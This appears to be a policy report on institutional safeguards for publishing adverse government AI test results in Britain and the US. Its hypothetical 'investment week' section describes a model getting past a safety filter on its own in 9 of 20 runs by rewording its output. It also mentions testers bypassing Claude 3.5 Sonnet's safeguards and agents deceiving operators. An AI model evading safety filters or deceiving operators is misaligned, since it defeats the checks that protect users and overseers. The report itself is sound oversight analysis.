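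A public register of tests deals with results that nobody writes up. Before each test, staff tell an outside body which model they will test, on what subject and with how many runs. The body keeps the entry sealed until the company releases the model. In the earlier example, where the department secretly tested half of the models, a model without a report had a 41% chance of being bad. If a register showed that the department had tested that model, the chance would rise to 77%. The register would also expose an evaluator that planned 30 runs and reported 12, or that published only aggregates.

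A register of tests takes little work to keep, though some entries on weapons would have to stay vague. Staff could evade it by running a test informally first and registering it only if the result looked harmless. An auditor could catch some of this by comparing the register with records of the evaluator's computer use.

Statistics offices use release calendars to prevent delay. An AI evaluator can't promise a report on a set date each month, because companies decide when to launch models, but it could promise one within 30 days of each launch. A fixed deadline would put pressure on staff to finish before they have enough data, so they would sometimes have to publish a partial result and explain its limits. A department could also meet the deadline with a report that contains almost nothing.

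Limits on pre-release access keep ministers from delaying or softening a report. Under the strictest version, ministers see only the final text, no more than 24 hours before release, and the evaluator publishes a list of everyone who saw it early. This gives ministers less time to prepare a response, and the rule needs an exception for urgent dangers. The limits fail if an official who also works for the evaluator sees the results anyway, or if advisers comment on early drafts.

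### Rules about ministers, money and staff

Ministers can prevent an awkward finding by telling the evaluator to study something else. A rule like Canada's would let the director ask for that instruction in writing and publish it before obeying. The rule adds little burden, though instructions about secret threats would need a confidential version. It does not help if the minister only hints, or if the director is too cautious to ask for a written instruction.

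A director with a fixed term, whom ministers can dismiss only for serious failings, has less reason to avoid risky tests or tone down reports. However, a poor director is also hard to remove. If ministers can reappoint the director, the director will worry about reappointment in the last year of the term, so a single longer term works better. Ministers can still choose someone compliant, or leave the post empty and rely on an acting head.

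A multi-year budget makes it harder for a government to stop tests by cutting the evaluator's funding, and it pays for staff to write up old results while they prepare for the next launch. But it also takes away some of the legislature's yearly control over spending. The government could still cap the number of staff, add duties without adding money, or ration computing power if the host department supplies it.

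Scientific integrity rules bar managers from changing technical findings for non-scientific reasons, and can let scientists attach a dissenting view. Whistleblower laws protect staff who report a breach. Together they discourage managers from softening bad results or leaving them unwritten. In the United States, the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 covers federal employees who report the censorship of research, if they reasonably believe that the censorship breaks the law or seriously endangers the public. It doesn't protect someone who gives classified results to a journalist. In Britain, workers generally lose protection if disclosing the information is an offence, for example under the Official Secrets Act. Someone has to investigate every complaint, including mistaken ones, which takes time. These safeguards also depend on staff who know their rights and are willing to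 risk their careers.

### Copies and checks outside the department

An evaluator that reports directly to the legislature sends each report to a committee and the minister at the same time, in the same words. Its director can also give evidence without asking permission. This makes it hard for the minister to delay or rewrite a report without the committee noticing. However, politicians may use the findings for party purposes, and classified reports require staff with clearance.

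The committee must also be able to get answers. The British committee waited almost two months for UK AISI to reply about a meeting that, according to Byrne, it had called "central to us gathering the evidence we need". In Washington, Khanna (2026) asked the commerce secretary about the centre's unpublished work, but as his committee's senior minority-party member he couldn't force an answer.

Under outside review of security redactions, someone with security clearance, such as a retired judge, would check each cut that officials want. The reviewer would publish a general reason for the cut and a date for reconsidering it. This would prevent officials from using security as an excuse to soften a report or reduce its findings to aggregate results. The review would add some delay and expose the secrets to one more person. Security agencies could defeat it by withholding background information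 the reviewer needs, and a reviewer without technical staff may accept the agencies' claims unchecked.

Joint publication with a foreign evaluator puts a second copy of the results out of the government's reach. This prevents delay and softening only if both partners hold the full results and either can publish alone. Companies may refuse to let evaluators share confidential information abroad, and the partner's government has its own interests. The two governments could also avoid trouble by jointly evaluating only models from third countries.

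### How the safeguards have worked

| Safeguard | What it mainly prevents | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory power to publish | Delay, softening | The Food Standards Agency eventually named supermarkets that sold contaminated chicken | It first delayed the names after industry and other departments objected |
| Register of tests begun | Unwritten results, aggregates | EFSA can reject an application that leaves out a registered study | EFSA's rule covers companies' studies, not a government's own tests |
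| Release calendar | Delay | The US labour bureau kept reporting bad figures after Trump dismissed its head | Argentina published false inflation figures every month |
| Limits on pre-release access | Delay, softening | Early price movements almost vanished after British ministers lost access | Trump posted American jobs figures about 12 hours early |
| Written, published instructions | Tests never run | Canada adopted the rule after the census dispute | A Canadian scientist described instructions that managers gave "off the record" |
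| Fixed term, dismissal for cause | Tests never run, softening | Agencies with stronger legal protection tend to lose fewer heads early | Trump dismissed the head of labour statistics during her four-year term |
| Multi-year budget | Tests never run, unwritten results | The Dutch planning bureaus have fairly steady funding and publish bad news | Hegseth cut the Pentagon tester's staff without changing its legal powers |
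| Integrity and whistleblower rules | Softening, unwritten results | No case isolates their effect | Only 34% of NOAA respondents said they needed no approval to speak to the media, though none did |
| Direct line to the legislature | Delay, softening | Congress received the Pentagon tester's bad report on Microsoft's goggles | The Atomic Energy Commission gave Congress no numbers from its 1965 study |
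| Outside review of redactions | Softening, aggregates | The EU can overrule a company's secrecy claim | Nobody reviews the Commission's own secrecy |
| Joint publication | Delay, softening | Eurostat continued to defend Greece's deficit figure | The last joint British-American reports on American models date from 2024 |

Ending early access in Britain is the only safeguard studied with a before-and-after test and a comparison group, and that test measured leaks. Most of the other evidence comes from single cases in which several safeguards operated at once. The Pentagon's tester, for example, is legally independent, has a right to see data and can report directly to Congress, so nobody can say how much each safeguard contributed. The case for a register is based more on theory than experience, though some British departments couldn't list their own research, which shows why one is needed.

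### A bad result in investment week

Suppose an AI company protects its new model with a filter, a separate program that blocks dangerous answers. On Monday, government testers give the model a long task that the filter should stop. In 9 of 20 runs, the model gets past the filter by itself, rewording its output until the filter lets it through. The true rate is probably between about 26% and 66%. On Thursday the government will announce that the company is investing £2 billion in a data centre, and the model goes on sale in three weeks.

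Under present British rules, UK AISI staff write a draft report before they receive the model, so they already have one. They tell the company the result, and it starts work on a fix. No published rule sets out who else may see the result that week. The institute sits in the Cabinet Office, and the AI minister also serves in the business department, which would probably be helping to prepare Thursday's announcement. Without ordering anything improper, the minister or his advisers could ask whether 20 runs were enough. That is a fair scientific question, and the testers might decide to run 40 more.

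The institute could still publish a full report on launch day. It has done so for American models, and the report would support the government's message. In October 2026 the AI minister told companies that if they couldn't adequately control the risks, they should "not release the system", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). But the institute could also keep the result private once the company had fixed the fault, or mention it without names in the next trends report. The rules allow all three, and outsiders who saw nothing would not know the institute had made a choice.

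Under present American practice, a finding involving an American company and a sum in dollars goes to the centre's acting head, who also runs NIST. It may also reach a White House office. Former officials quoted by ABC News say the centre's officials were recently asked to report there informally. If the White House is hosting Thursday's event, the people with the most to lose from the finding could be among the first to hear of it.

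A public report is unlikely. The centre has not published one on a specific American model since December 2024, and the reported instruction of June 2026 may still apply. The centre would probably warn the company privately. Months later, the model's score might appear in a report on a Chinese competitor, as evidence of American strength. A journalist who suspected more could request the records, but the lawsuit over the government's testing framework produced mostly blacked-out pages.

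**Under a protected design**, the testers register the 20 runs before they begin. On Monday they tell the company the results, and it has ten days to correct factual errors. They don't tell ministers, because the model isn't on sale and nobody is in immediate danger, and Thursday's announcement goes ahead. If they had found an urgent threat, they would have had to warn ministers at once and record the date.

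In the second week, the outside reviewer agrees to withhold the wording that fooled the filter until the company has fixed the fault, but for no more than 90 days. The testers then try the repaired model. Ministers receive the final text the day before the launch. On launch day, the outside body opens the register entry, and the evaluator publishes the model's name, the 9 runs out of 20, the range and the result of the second test. A parliamentary committee gets the same text. If the company postpones the launch, the outside body still opens the entry after six months.

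Ministers won't like this, because they will have praised the company three weeks earlier without knowing about the fault, and they may feel that their own staff let them embarrass themselves. But they can truthfully say that they didn't interfere. If the repair worked, the company can also point to a good result from testers who had just published a bad one. The design fails if the evaluator never chooses the company's model for testing, though the committee could at least ask why a well-known domestic model was missing from the register.

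### What reformers have proposed

Most British proposals focus more on giving UK AISI power over companies than on its freedom from ministers. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament). A House of Lords question that October was about binding regulatory functions, and the peer who raised the Fable 5 and Mythos tests in June 2026 wanted a power to delay or prevent launches.

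A power to block launches could make UK AISI publish less. A regulator that may have to defend its decision in court has a reason to keep its evidence private, as the EU's AI Office does. A law for UK AISI should therefore deal with publication separately from that power, and Section 19 of the Food Standards Act is a model for this. By October 2026 the AI minister was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office said the government would consider how companies and operators could report serious AI incidents and near misses, using the regime in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. That would give the government more information, but the announcement included no duty to publish any of it.

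American bills mainly aim to make the testing centre permanent. The House science committee approved Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act on 25 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Its supporters wanted more than $20 million for the centre, but a House rule limited them to a ceiling set by the appropriations committee (Transformer). In the Senate, Todd Young's bill S 3952 would also write the centre into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards.

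Making the centre permanent would protect it from abolition and might help it recruit, but would do less to get adverse findings published. Transformer describes the House bill as letting the centre do what it already does with more stability, and publishing isn't among the duties in the centre's mission statement. Unless Congress adds a publication clause, the White House could obey the new law and still keep every report on an American model private. The most direct American request for publication is a non-binding letter, which the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) announced three weeks after the publication halt became known.

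The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with Lori Trahan, would go further. It would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license and supervise private organisations that audit AI models. Companies would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's advice. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In Transformer's view, this provision left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

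Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, released a framework in October that would require continuous testing by the government and outside groups. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that it would also require developers to disclose their models' risks and report safety incidents. An aide suggested that national security experts should test whether models help with weapons, while outside groups might be better at testing whether AI agents deceive their operators. Developers' disclosures would reduce the harm if a government evaluator didn't publish its results, but each company would be describing its own failures. The framework has no legislative text yet, and Cantwell isn't involved in the separate AI bill that Senate Majority Leader John Thune is working on.

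Another option is a federally funded research and development centre, such as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which an outside organisation runs for the government under a long-term contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes one for the Commerce Department. The Federation thinks the freedom to publish would attract researchers. Such a centre could also pay more than the civil service, where the limit for most workers is often half of what new PhDs earn at AI companies. A small centre might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and recent ones took about 18 months to set up.

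The laboratory's staff would be one step further from ministers, but the department would still choose the contractor, fund it and decide whether to renew the contract. The Federation quotes experts who think the best sponsors set the goals and leave the methods to the laboratory. That protects the staff's freedom to choose how they test more than their freedom to publish the results. The proposal also gives the laboratory the job of supporting American AI exports, so the conflict between promotion and testing would remain even after testing moved out of the department. A contract with a clear right to publish would solve part of this problem, and Commerce could write one without waiting for Congress.

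Some reformers would rely on evaluators outside government. In a September 2026 letter, ARI (2026), an American campaign group, and 19 other organisations asked Senate leaders for mandatory, independent audits of advanced models, but not for the government's own centre to have the right to publish. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, so that developers would no longer pick their own. An outside auditor does not answer to a minister, but a developer that chooses and pays the auditor may be just as keen to avoid bad news.

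Outside evaluators could publish findings about a ministry's favourite company more easily than civil servants can. However, they would find it harder to test whether AI models can help with classified weapons work, and without legal rights they would depend on contracts that may forbid publication. They would therefore work better alongside a government evaluator than in place of one. For the existing British and American units, passing a short law on publication would be quicker than building a new institution, and the units would keep their staff and their links to security agencies.

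### Would developers walk away?

Access is voluntary in both countries, so developers might stop supplying models if they thought the results would become public. Anthropic withheld a model from UK AISI in September 2026, but after a White House request, not a dispute over publication. In November 2024 the institute had published its finding that testers routinely got past the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic still supplied later models, including Mythos and Fable 5.

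The right to publish might be worth some loss of access to models. Suppose an evaluator tests 40 models, 12 of which are bad, and its department publishes a fifth of adverse findings. The public learns about two or three of the bad models. If the evaluator gains the right to publish but loses access to ten models as a result, it might find nine bad ones among the other 30 and publish its findings on eight. About three bad models would go untested, and their developers would get no private warning. The number could be higher, since companies with weak safeguards have the most reason to refuse access.

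A register could limit this loss by listing refusals as well as tests. Governments could also buy AI only from companies that accept testing, or require access by law as the EU does. A company can't keep a product it sells away from the evaluator for long. American safety officials crash-test cars and publish the data, and an AI evaluator can similarly test a model after launch, though too late to prevent the first harm.

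### Would attackers benefit?

Burnham told MPs on 30 November 2026 that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyber-attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, and that AI had been used in an attack on the work and pensions ministry (The Straits Times). A government facing such attacks has good reason to worry about what its testers publish.

Most of the risk of publishing comes from the attack method, which the evaluator can withhold. In the example above, attackers would learn that the filter could fail but not how to make it fail. That would still help them by showing them where to look. But skilled attackers probably try every major model anyway, while a hospital choosing a product has no team to do the same. The hospital therefore gains more from the warning than the attackers do, at least once the company has had time to fix the fault.

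The outside reviewer might reasonably agree to withhold most of a report if the model's weights are public and nobody can repair the fault, or if the test was based on secret intelligence. The register would still show that the test took place, so a committee could ask about it in private.

### Would anyone listen?

An evaluator could also lose influence by becoming independent. Transformer found that UK AISI had more influence across government than its American counterpart, and pointed to the UK staff's close links with the prime minister's office and the intelligence services. An independent body can be ignored, as the American air accident investigators were over the DC-10's cargo door.

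Being inside a department doesn't guarantee influence. The American centre's tests seem to have made little difference when its department blocked Mythos and Fable. Most of the safeguards also keep the evaluator inside its department, so a director can brief the prime minister every week and still control the final text of a report. A legislature worried that the evaluator will have too little influence can copy the rule for air accidents and require the minister to answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days.

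### If only a few are possible

The three most important safeguards are a register of tests begun, a duty to publish in the evaluator's own words by a deadline, and a copy sent automatically to the legislature. A register would show outsiders that a report was missing, but they couldn't get the report without a duty to publish. A department could evade that duty by hiding tests if it didn't have to register them. The copy guards against a director who changes their mind, as happened with the Pentagon's weapons reports, because the legislature already has the text.

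This combination does little to ensure that tests are run in the first place. A protected budget and the rule on written instructions should therefore be the next priorities. A fixed term for the director is useful but less important, since it protects timid directors as well as brave ones.

A British minister could introduce the register, a release calendar and limits on early access as policy within weeks, much as the Dutch prime minister did for the planning bureaus, but a later government could withdraw them just as quickly. In the United States, the reported pressure comes from the White House, which could waive any rule it had made for itself. The first priority there should therefore be the copy to Congress, and it needs to be required by law.
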